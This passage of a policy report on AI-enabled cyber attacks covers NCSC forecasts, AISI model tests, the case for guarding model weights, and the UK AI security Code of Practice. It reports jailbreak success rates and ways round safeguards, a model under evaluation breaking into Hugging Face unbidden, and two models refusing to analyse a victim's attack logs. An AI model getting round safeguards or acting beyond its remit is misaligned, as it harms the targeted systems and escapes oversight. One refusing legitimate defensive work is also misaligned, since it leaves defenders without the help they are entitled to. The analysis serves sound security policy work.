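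Safeguards affect who can use this capability. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. An attacker would have to keep succeeding throughout a long operation, but could retry after a refusal.

### Flaws in real software

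Simulated networks only approximate real ones, so tests on software in real use are a useful check. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports that the model found an unknown flaw in the latest version of a widely used open-source database and wrote a working exploit for it. In a separate evaluation, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days by itself, according to SecurityWeek. These results show that the model can do such work, but not how reliably.

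*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Software makers' updates are consistent with this. Richard Horne, chief executive of the British NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the team behind the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that officials saw this surge as evidence that AI was already changing cyber security.

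OpenAI's top grade for its models' cyber capability is "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this grade if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had graded earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

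### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

An early case of a cyber campaign run largely by AI became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Some of the passwords that the model listed as obtained did not work.

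A year later, the NCSC described more widespread AI-assisted attacks. On 24 November 2026 it said it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". In this software, AI agents probe a network for weaknesses, and security professionals use it to test their clients' defences. Attackers had combined it with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

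The best known of these frameworks at the time was Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published by Microsoft researchers on 1 December, describes a similar case, in which AI assistance sped up intrusions into Linux servers.

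The NCSC said none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The advantage came from speed, persistence and low cost. An agent can check every internet-facing system an organisation owns and keep trying, learning from each failure. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use by agents or people. The NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

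The "marked rise" is not quantified, and the NCSC's annual figures end just before it. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to Constantin's account of its Annual Review. In the previous year, 204 of the 429 incidents that needed its support were nationally significant. The number of serious incidents therefore fell during a year in which models improved greatly. That may reflect better defences, chance or changes in how the NCSC classifies incidents, but there is no sign in the figures that AI had made serious attacks on the UK more common by August.

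The Annual Review also shows that most successful attacks relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering rather than new methods. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. AI could have helped with any of these, but the figures do not show how often it did.

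### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

The NCSC extended its forecast to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which also covers current trends. Its Annual Review, published on 3 November 2026, includes judgements for the same period. The NCSC forecast an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure and judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and judged it "highly likely" that China intends to.

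*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's review, says AI is "unlikely" to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Horne had forecast in June that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The attacks since September suggest that this has already begun, although "at scale" has no agreed threshold.

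The judgement about ransomware is easier to test because one clear case would confirm it, but a case could still be disputed. It is unclear whether "AI-powered" covers both ordinary malware written with AI and malware that calls a model while it runs. The word "routinely" is even vaguer. Horne's warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months does not use the probability yardstick.

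The NCSC has been more hopeful about defence than these warnings suggest. In the Annual Review it said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them, but that they would need investment and discipline to benefit. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expected AI to help attackers more in the short term, since autonomous defences were not yet reliable. Both views could be right if defenders catch up later, but the NCSC did not say when that would happen.

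### The forecasts one by one

The table covers the main judgements from 2024 and 2025.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI increases the number and impact of attacks | Rise reported since September 2026; not visible in earlier UK counts |
| AI mostly improves existing techniques | Held for observed attacks |
| AI tools spread to more attackers | Held |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws becomes the main development | Held for finding flaws; less clear for attacks |
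| Only skilled actors who adapt or build models get better at finding zero-days | Overtaken in tests |
| Difficult stages of an attack depend on human expertise (to early 2026) | Largely held, then overtaken in tests |
| AI-assisted attacks become harder to identify and track | Not so far |
| A digital divide leaves critical systems more exposed | Cannot yet be judged |
| Fully automated advanced attacks remain unlikely | Still open, but on weaker grounds |

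The NCSC was most confident in its forecast that attacks would become more numerous and more damaging, but that forecast is among the hardest to check. The first assessment's two-year period ended in January 2026, well before the rise that the NCSC reported. In the middle of that period, nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the next, but they then fell to 80. These totals don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Without AI, there might have been even fewer attacks, so the forecast could be right even though the total fell.

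By contrast, the NCSC's claim that AI would mainly improve existing techniques has good support. It closely matches the NCSC's own description of the autumn attacks. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of state and non-state attackers access to intrusion capability. The mix of groups using Artex fits that judgement.

The NCSC was right to put vulnerability research first in 2025. Models have since found more flaws than software makers can easily handle. It is less clear whether attackers have benefited. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the rise in discoveries. The "marked rise" announced three weeks later concerned old weaknesses, not the newly discovered ones, so it does not contradict this. Defenders may be fixing flaws before attackers reach them, or attackers may still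 have enough old flaws to exploit. A skilled attacker could also be using new flaws undetected.

The NCSC was too cautious in expecting AI to improve zero-day discovery only for skilled actors who could fine-tune a model or build a system around one. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, found zero-days in testing without an attacker having to adapt it. Anyone who has such a model with its safeguards off therefore needs less expertise. Few attackers have one, so the forecast may still describe who finds zero-days in practice, but because of limited access rather than limited skill.

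The 2024 judgement on human expertise held up fairly well. No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, three months after the two-year forecast period ended. The campaign that Anthropic reported took place within that period, and people still approved its critical steps. But the model did most of the technical work, so the NCSC's rating of "minimal uplift" for moving across a network already looked low for at least one state-backed group.

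AI-enabled attacks have been easier to detect than the NCSC expected. In 2025 it said partly automated attacks were "highly likely" to be harder to identify and track unless defenders had effective AI. In November 2026 it described the new frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be designed for stealth. Stealthy attacks are also the least likely to appear in the NCSC's evidence.

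The forecast of a digital divide runs to 2027, and testing it would require evidence about many organisations' defences. The government has tested frontier models on its own networks in a project called DROMOS, which found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. Organisations that cannot afford similar work, or cannot fix what it finds, will presumably fall behind, but it is not known how many there are.

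### Does "unlikely to 2027" still stand?

In 2025 the NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely" to 2027, which means a chance of about 25% to 35% on the probability yardstick. The end date of the forecast is ambiguous. ISMS.online paraphrased it as "before 2027", which would leave less than four weeks of the forecast period as of early December 2026. If the period includes all of 2027, more than a year remains.

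The Zero Energy results undermine the reasoning behind the forecast. The NCSC wrote that skilled actors "will need to remain in the loop", but two models have now broken into a carefully secured simulated network without a human in the loop, in every completed run and for a few hundred dollars. The simulation had no active defenders, so it does not show that the same attack would succeed against a company with a good security team. But many organisations have no such team, and most have worse security than Zero Energy.

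The closest thing to a real example was an accidental intrusion in the summer of 2026. According to *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, a model under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. Whether this counts depends on what the NCSC meant by "attack", since no hostile group chose the target, and by "advanced", which it did not define.

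Attackers' own operations have so far fallen short in either autonomy or sophistication. A capable group ran the 2025 campaign, but the operation needed human approval at important points. The autumn 2026 frameworks were highly automated but relied on familiar weaknesses, and people may have taken over once the agents had a foothold.

Fully automated attacks could remain unobserved for several reasons. Criminals who can get in through an unpatched server don't need anything more advanced. A state that has spent months preparing an operation may want a person to approve each step, because a mistake by an agent could expose the whole effort. Even if a fully automated attack did occur, investigators might be unable to tell from the victim's network records whether a person was giving instructions.

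The forecast has not failed, and if it runs only to the end of December 2026, it may well come true. If it covers the whole of 2027, though, a chance of one in four to one in three looks too low. No model could do what the NCSC described when it made the estimate, but at least two can now do much of it in a test. An attacker would mainly need access to one of them without its safeguards.

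## The argument from cyber capability to protecting model weights

Stealing a model's weights is one way to get a capable model without its safeguards. The argument for guarding weights more closely than developers would on their own has six premises. AISI, the NCSC and the UK government have each published parts of this argument, but none of the documents covered here contains all of it.

1. Frontier models give attackers capability uplift that they cannot get elsewhere.
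2. Developers hold this uplift back by controlling access to their models and applying safeguards.
3. Weight theft removes those controls.
4. Capable attackers can steal weights and can afford to run the model.
5. The thief's advantage lasts long enough to matter.
6. Developers left alone will protect weights less than the public interest requires.

If the first five claims are true, weight theft could seriously harm the public. The sixth gives someone other than the developer, such as a government or a large customer, a reason to press for better protection.

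### Premise 1: uplift that attackers cannot get elsewhere

AISI comes closest to stating this. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the most capable models in its cyber tests have consistently been closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that open-weight models will likely reach comparable capability during 2027, which implies that attackers cannot yet download a model that capable.

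In January 2024 the NCSC judged that attackers mainly lacked data, expertise and money. It wrote that, with public models available, they already had little need to build their own technology, especially for simple operations such as targeted phishing. If access to a model was not the main constraint, a thief who copied one would still have lacked most of what an advanced attack requires.

That was reasonable for the models of 2024, which could not have carried out an advanced attack whoever held them. It is much less convincing for a model that can plan an intrusion and build its own tools, because the model then supplies much of the expertise. The 2024 view can even support protecting weights. Training a model takes data, expertise and money, and the weights are the result. If those inputs are scarce, a thief who copies the weights benefits from them without having to obtain them. A state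 with a large collection of malware could then use it to train the stolen model further.

A sceptic can argue that a stolen frontier model may add little, because attackers already manage well without one. Some of the attackers in autumn 2026 used cheap open-weight models against old weaknesses. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the free open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

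The difference appears on harder tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that leading US models averaged 76.2% and that Kimi K3 was far behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, shows how quickly the gap can narrow. The newer Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed AISI's hardest range. The premise therefore holds for the newest closed models and the hardest tasks, but it will eventually stop being true of any particular model.

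### Premise 2: safeguards hold the uplift back

The NCSC implies this premise in its 2025 forecast that skilled criminals will concentrate on getting around safeguards, since they would have no reason to do so if safeguards did not limit misuse. AISI supports it more directly by listing what the developer of a closed model can do about misuse: detect and disrupt it, improve safeguards when weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

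Controlling access also lets a developer treat users differently according to risk. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users, and that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

But safeguards can be bypassed, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. An attacker who can bypass a model's safeguards does not need to steal the model, and neither did those who bought access from illegal resellers in 2026.

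Imperfect safeguards can still make misuse much harder. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The figure applies only to certain categories of malicious request, and safeguards vary a lot between models. A developer can also fix a weakness or close an account in the middle of an operation, and the attacker's requests leave a record on its servers. Someone running a stolen copy avoids both the interruption and the record. As safeguards improve, theft should become more attractive compared with misuse, because attackers can do less with an ordinary account while stolen weights remain as useful as before.

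### Premise 3: theft removes the controls

AISI states that users of open-weight models can escape monitoring, filters and bans, and can often easily reverse refusal training. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

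Everything AISI says about downloaded models also applies to stolen ones. The UK government's January 2026 call for information, however, does not describe what a thief could do with the weights.

AISI's Zero Energy tests, run with the models' cyber safeguards off, are a reasonable approximation of the capability a thief would get from stolen weights, and certainly a better one than tests with safeguards on. AISI did not present the results as an estimate of this. A thief might get worse results than AISI, because removing refusals could damage the model and the developer's engineers would not be there to help. But months of practice and further training on hacking could also lead to better results.

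Stealing a model gives it to one group, which limits the harm compared with publishing it for everyone. A state would probably want to keep a stolen model secret. But one group can run many copies at once, and criminals have an incentive to sell access. A thief could also post the files online, and nobody could then recall them.

### Premise 4: attackers can steal weights and run them

In its call for information, the UK government described AI models as "increasingly attractive targets for sophisticated attackers" and expected threats to grow in sophistication and persistence. This establishes a motive for theft, but the government did not estimate the chance that a theft would succeed or cite a case of one. Its research list includes better ways to detect intruders who move through the high-speed links between AI chips or copy data out over them, which implies some doubt about existing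 defences.

Stealing weights is difficult because an intruder has to get into a wealthy technology company, find very large files and copy them out without anyone stopping the transfer. The lack of a cited case is weak evidence that these obstacles work, since a developer may not notice a theft and a government might not publicise one it knew about. An insider may already have access to the weights. AI could also make a break-in easier, as the Zero Energy results suggest, although a frontier developer would have a security team watching for one.

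AISI's figures for ordinary use are a starting point for estimating the cost of running a stolen frontier model, which no UK document gives. One attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A thief would probably pay more per run than a customer does, because they would have to buy or rent enough specialised chips to hold the whole model and would leave them idle more often than a company serving millions of people. If this made each run ten times as expensive, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would rise from $168 to $1,680, which a state or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford. Getting the chips may be harder than covering that cost. The premise is plausible for well-resourced states and perhaps for the richest criminals,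 but not for the novices in the NCSC's forecasts.

### Premise 5: the advantage lasts long enough

Eventually, someone will publish an open-weight model as good as the stolen one, and the thief will then have little advantage over other attackers. AISI sees the time before open-weight models catch up as a chance for defenders to fix their systems first, using the best closed models. It has not applied this idea to theft, so UK documents only imply that the thief's advantage is temporary.

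Researchers measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry did this with Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI has also measured the lag in general capability.

| Estimate | What it rests on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
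| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months for the best open-weight model |
| NCSC, December 2026, as reported by KBY Technologies | AISI's reporting | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |

These estimates measure different skills, so they do not really conflict. AISI considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them, but the ranges are closer to what an attacker would want the model for.

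Suppose that open-weight models catch up five months after a closed model's release, and that a thief needs one month to get the stolen copy running. If the theft happens on release day, the thief has an advantage for 5 − 1 = 4 months. If it happens three months before release, the advantage lasts 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 months. In general:

advantage = lag + months stolen before release − months to set up

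The next table applies this to lags of four to seven months, with one month to set up.

| Lag | Stolen 3 months before release | Stolen at release | Stolen 3 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 5 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The date of the theft matters as much as the choice between the lowest and highest estimates of the lag. However, the first column is a best case for the thief, because three months before its release a model may still be in training and less capable than the final version.

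A lag of five months is realistic. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A thief who stole Mythos 5 on its release day and needed a month to set it up would have had about four months to use it before anyone could download a model that matched it on AISI's three new ranges.

Four months is long enough for a thief to attempt many attacks with a stolen model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so one copy could make about 187 attempts of that length in 120 days, and a thief could run several copies. Many attempts would fail against networks with a security team, but the thief would not need many to succeed.

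Still, expensive security may seem hard to justify if it denies a thief only a few months' lead over open-weight models, especially if those models keep up when the frontier jumps. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. If open-weight models had stayed on the old trend, a thief would have had a much longer lead. AISI said in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. By December one open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and frontier models "has broadly held".

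The main reply is that the harm can outlast the advantage. An intruder who hides in a power company's network in the second month may still be there a year later, and the theft of designs cannot be undone. Some skills may also spread more slowly than others, as Kimi K3's weak results on browser exploits suggest. A thief who wanted a model to write them might keep an advantage for longer than the average lag implies.

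### Premise 6: developers will protect weights too little

The UK government has not taken a position on this. It asked industry who would buy stronger security for AI infrastructure and "what level of investment is appropriate given the threats". The NCSC has warned that developers may put fast releases ahead of security, but it has not said that they underprotect weights in particular.

The closest support for the premise is the NCSC's view of the wider technology industry. Martin reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but that commercial incentives to do so "are not sufficient". In 2026 the government announced plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Both points are about products in general, so they support the premise only by analogy.

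The analogy is imperfect because a frontier developer that loses its weights is itself a victim, and few companies have anything more valuable to protect. When a company sells an insecure router, its customers suffer most of the damage.

But other people bear some of the loss from a theft. Suppose a security programme costs £200 million and cuts the chance of theft from 15% to 5%. A theft would cost the developer £1 billion in lost business and cost other people £4 billion in cyber attacks. The programme would save the developer an expected £100 million, which is less than it costs, but it would save the developer and others a combined £500 million. A developer that considered only its own losses would turn it down, even though the public would benefit.

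These figures are invented. The real gap would be larger if the thief were an intelligence agency that never competed for the developer's customers, and smaller if customers left after a theft or courts made the developer compensate victims. Strong security can also slow a company's everyday work, which the UK government acknowledged when it said that protections must not undermine performance and availability. This premise is the least supported of the six because we lack evidence on what developers spend on security and how well it works.

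### Four hard cases

Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal. Stealing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights between the model's release in October and their publication in November would have gained a thief a few weeks at most. The argument is still relevant to the decision to publish, because a dangerous model without safeguards is at least as worrying in everyone's hands as in one thief's. AISI accepts this, and says publishing the weights of such a model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also says open-weight models have benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

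The argument is stronger for a state with good hackers and a weak AI industry than for one that can train its own models, which has less to gain from theft. In 2025 the NCSC considered skilled actors who could "build sovereign AI systems dedicated to vulnerability exploitation". If such a state's own models are two months behind the frontier and it needs one month to set up a stolen copy, stealing a model at release gives it that capability only one month sooner. The states with the best AI programmes may also be among those most able to break into a developer, so premises 1 and 4 may be hardest to satisfy together. Theft could still save such a state the cost of training and show it how a competitor built its model.

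Weight security does not stop a rival that uses distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Guarding weights would be largely pointless if distillation copied everything, but it may not. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on browser exploits. If that is right, the hardest cyber skills are also the hardest to copy from answers, and the weights are still worth protecting. One model's results are thin evidence, since Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 less on browser exploits.

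The argument is strongest for an unreleased model. No outsider has access to it, so attackers get none of its uplift while the developer keeps control of it. Defenders have not been able to use it to find and fix their own flaws. A thief would also gain an advantage before the usual lag begins. If the developer decides the model is too dangerous to release, that advantage could last until someone else trains an equally capable one. The UK government's research programme covers the computers that developers use for training as well as those that serve customers, but the call for information does not single out unreleased models.

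### The case for hardening defenders instead

One can accept that stolen weights are dangerous and still think that governments should concentrate on defending potential targets. If open-weight models catch up within months, guarding weights only delays the spread of a capability. Good security helps protect a hospital whether its attacker has stolen, downloaded, jailbroken or trained a model, while better weight security helps only against theft.

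The NCSC's evidence supports this view. The attacks it described in autumn 2026 mostly exploited weaknesses that basic security would have removed. Martin reported that even state-linked hackers often used flaws for which a fix was available. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes Richard Horne as saying that many significant incidents are possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet recognised security standards.

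There is also a practical argument for defending networks. British networks are within the UK's jurisdiction, while most frontier developers are not, so the government can strengthen network defences without relying on those companies. It has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, disconnect or replace those they cannot maintain, and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)".

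Keeping models closed can even hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs. Both refused, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). Open-weight models may therefore help defenders when a closed model's safeguards block their work.

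The weakness of this case is that hardening takes time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) covers a blog post in which David Chismon of the NCSC explained why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's AI agent can tell when an exploit has worked, but a defender's agent often cannot tell whether its action has succeeded. Its mistakes can also cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, for example if a faulty patch cuts off remote staff. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon told organisations not to wait for autonomous defences and to keep improving security "the traditional way".

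Fast patching also has limits. In the Firefox experiment that Epoch AI reported, the fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, so a user who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed.

Hardening and weight protection usually do not compete for the same money, because developers pay to guard their weights while governments and other organisations pay for their own defences. They do compete for officials' attention and skilled security staff, so priorities matter. How much a delay helps depends on who uses it. A large software company that can fix hundreds of flaws in a single update could do a great deal with four extra months. A hospital that cannot replace an old scanner until 2030 would gain almost nothing from the extra time and would do better to disconnect the scanner from the internet now.

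## What the Code of Practice and the ETSI standard require

One of the Code's 72 provisions names model weights. It requires developers to give weights "proportionate protections" where they could be confidential. ETSI has since copied that requirement word for word into a European standard. Several other provisions also make weights harder to steal, although the UK government wrote most of them to address other risks.

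### From guidelines to Code

The Code builds on the NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* from November 2023. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published the guidelines, said they were mainly for providers of AI systems who use hosted models or external APIs. A company that uses someone else's model through an API has no weights to protect.

DSIT's May 2024 draft of the Code had 12 principles. *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

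Respondents were less sure that the draft was detailed enough. Of the 107 who answered that question, 45% said it was, 32% said it was not and 23% did not know. (The 45% were the largest group, though the government called them "a majority".) Many asked for guidance on how to follow the Code. The government said it would not add sub-provisions because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, but it did add a few, including the one on weights. It also commissioned a guide from the technology company Kainos, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which gives examples of how different organisations could meet the provisions. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft of the guide.

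A minority of respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory. The government declined, citing support for its own plan. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few gave figures. The government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security, and that following the Code could help a company stand out from its competitors. Both points concern the company's own interests and do not cover thefts that mostly harm other people. That harm to others is the main reason to think developers will protect weights too little.

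The government added the provision on weights after respondents had seen the draft, "to recognise the potential confidentiality of training data and model weights". The 88% support for Principle 5, which now contains the provision, was therefore for a version without it. The government also added a provision on outputs that reveal how a model works, and the whole of Principle 13, on disposal. It credited both additions to respondents' feedback, but did not explain where the weights provision came from.

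The government said the Code covers frontier AI, but it limited the consultation to security risks *to* AI and left risks *from* AI to other teams. Weight theft involves both kinds of risk, but the Code addresses the theft regardless of what the stolen model could do.

### Principles, roles and verbs

The Code groups its 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
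|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 5 |
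| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

Most of the duties fall on three roles. Suppose a hospital buys access to an AI company's model to run an appointment assistant. The company is a Developer because it created the model. The hospital is a System Operator because it deploys the model, and it is also a Developer if it adapts the model. Whoever controls permissions for the patient data the assistant uses is a Data Custodian. The Code also defines End-users, such as the hospital's staff and patients, and Affected Entities, which are people and technologies that the system affects less directly.

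A frontier developer that trains a model and runs it would be both a Developer and a System Operator. The Code covers organisations that create AI systems for their own use, so a frontier model that its developer uses internally is in scope even before release. The Code is not meant for academics whose experimental systems will never be deployed. Companies that only sell other people's models, without developing or deploying them, are probably also outside it.

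The voluntary Code uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for possibilities. The choice of verb can matter for protecting weights. Under Provision 3.4, Developers and System Operators "should" continuously monitor and review their infrastructure, which is one way to notice an intruder. The government said in its consultation response that it had changed this "should" to "shall", but the published Code still uses "should", and ETSI kept that wording. A company can therefore leave out this monitoring and still claim to follow the Code.

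### The provision that names weights

Provision 5.4.2 says that "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place" for training data and model weights that "could be confidential". Neither the Code's glossary nor ETSI's list of terms defines model weights.

The duty applies to any model whose weights could be confidential, regardless of what the model can do. It can therefore cover both a bank's fraud detector and a frontier model that can break into company networks. It excludes weights that a developer has already published, but covers confidential weights until their release, even if the developer intends to publish them next month.

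Only Developers have this duty, whereas provision 5.4, on protecting sensitive data, also applies to System Operators, Data Custodians and End-users. Suppose a cloud company keeps a copy of a developer's weights to run the model for customers. If the company does not adapt the model, it has no duty under 5.4.2 to protect that copy. It would probably still be a System Operator, with a more general duty to secure its assets. Provision 6.6 recommends that developers' contracts with cloud companies support the Code's infrastructure requirements, but those requirements do not include 5.4.2.

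The government did not define "proportionate", so the wording alone does not settle how much protection a developer owes.

### Other provisions that protect weights

A developer may have many copies of a model's weights, including versions saved during training, versions adapted for particular customers, backups and the copies used to answer users' requests. Provision 5.1 requires a comprehensive inventory of assets and the connections between them. Provision 5.2 requires processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure those assets. Neither provision mentions weights, but a good inventory helps protect them against theft because a company needs to know where every copy is to secure it.

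Protecting a model against sabotage can make it easier to steal. Provision 5.3.1 recommends that System Operators be able to restore a system to a known good state after an attack. Sotiropoulos suggests that a provider of large language models keep secure copies of its weight files and training checkpoints for this purpose. These backups help the provider recover if someone tampers with the model, but they also give attackers more copies to steal.

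Provision 6.1 covers access control, meaning the rules on who and what can reach a system. Developers and System Operators have to evaluate their existing rules and "identify appropriate measures" to secure their models, data, APIs and training pipelines. Read literally, the provision would let a company identify measures without implementing them, but the duty in 5.2 to secure assets closes much of that gap.

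Provision 6.3 requires developers to create dedicated environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access it needs. For example, an engineer who maintains the billing website should not be able to open the files of a model in training.

The government explains provision 6.3 in terms of training data, which it wants developers to keep inside the training and development environments unless the data is public. Weights eventually have to leave those environments, because the developer must copy them to the servers that run the model for customers. The provision therefore protects weights most before a model's release, when stealing them would give a thief the longest lead over open-weight models.

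Provisions 6.2 and 9.4 deal with attackers who never access the weight files. Under 6.2, a developer that offers an API must apply controls, such as rate limits, against attacks made through the API. Sotiropoulos suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" to prevent users from extracting a model's responses in bulk, and leaves the company to choose X.

A per-user limit does little against someone with many accounts. If X is 60, one account could collect 60 × 60 × 24 = 86,400 answers a day, and a hundred accounts could collect 8.64 million. A lower limit would slow the copying but could also frustrate customers with good reason to send many requests. Sotiropoulos also suggests looking for suspicious patterns, such as sudden spikes in repetitive queries, which could reveal extraction that stays within the limits.

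Provision 9.4 recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reverse engineer "non-public aspects of the model or the training data". In Sotiropoulos's example, a fraud detector returns a broad risk category instead of an exact score, because exact scores could show an attacker how the model reaches its decisions. This is less useful against someone distilling a general-purpose chatbot, who copies the model using its ordinary answers. Customers pay for those same answers, so the developer cannot simply filter them out.

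Principle 13 covers the end of a model's life. If a company transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data, it has to involve Data Custodians and dispose of the assets securely. If it retires a model, it has to delete "applicable data and configuration details", which does not clearly include weights. Sotiropoulos's example for a fraud detection company includes deleting the weights, but the matching example for a language model provider mentions only the data that customers uploaded. A retired frontier model might still be valuable to a thief, at least until open-weight models match it.

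### What the Implementation Guide adds on weights

Sotiropoulos applies the provisions to four cases: an organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, a software company with a fraud detector, a company that sells API access to its own large language model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access model. The company selling API access most resembles a frontier developer.

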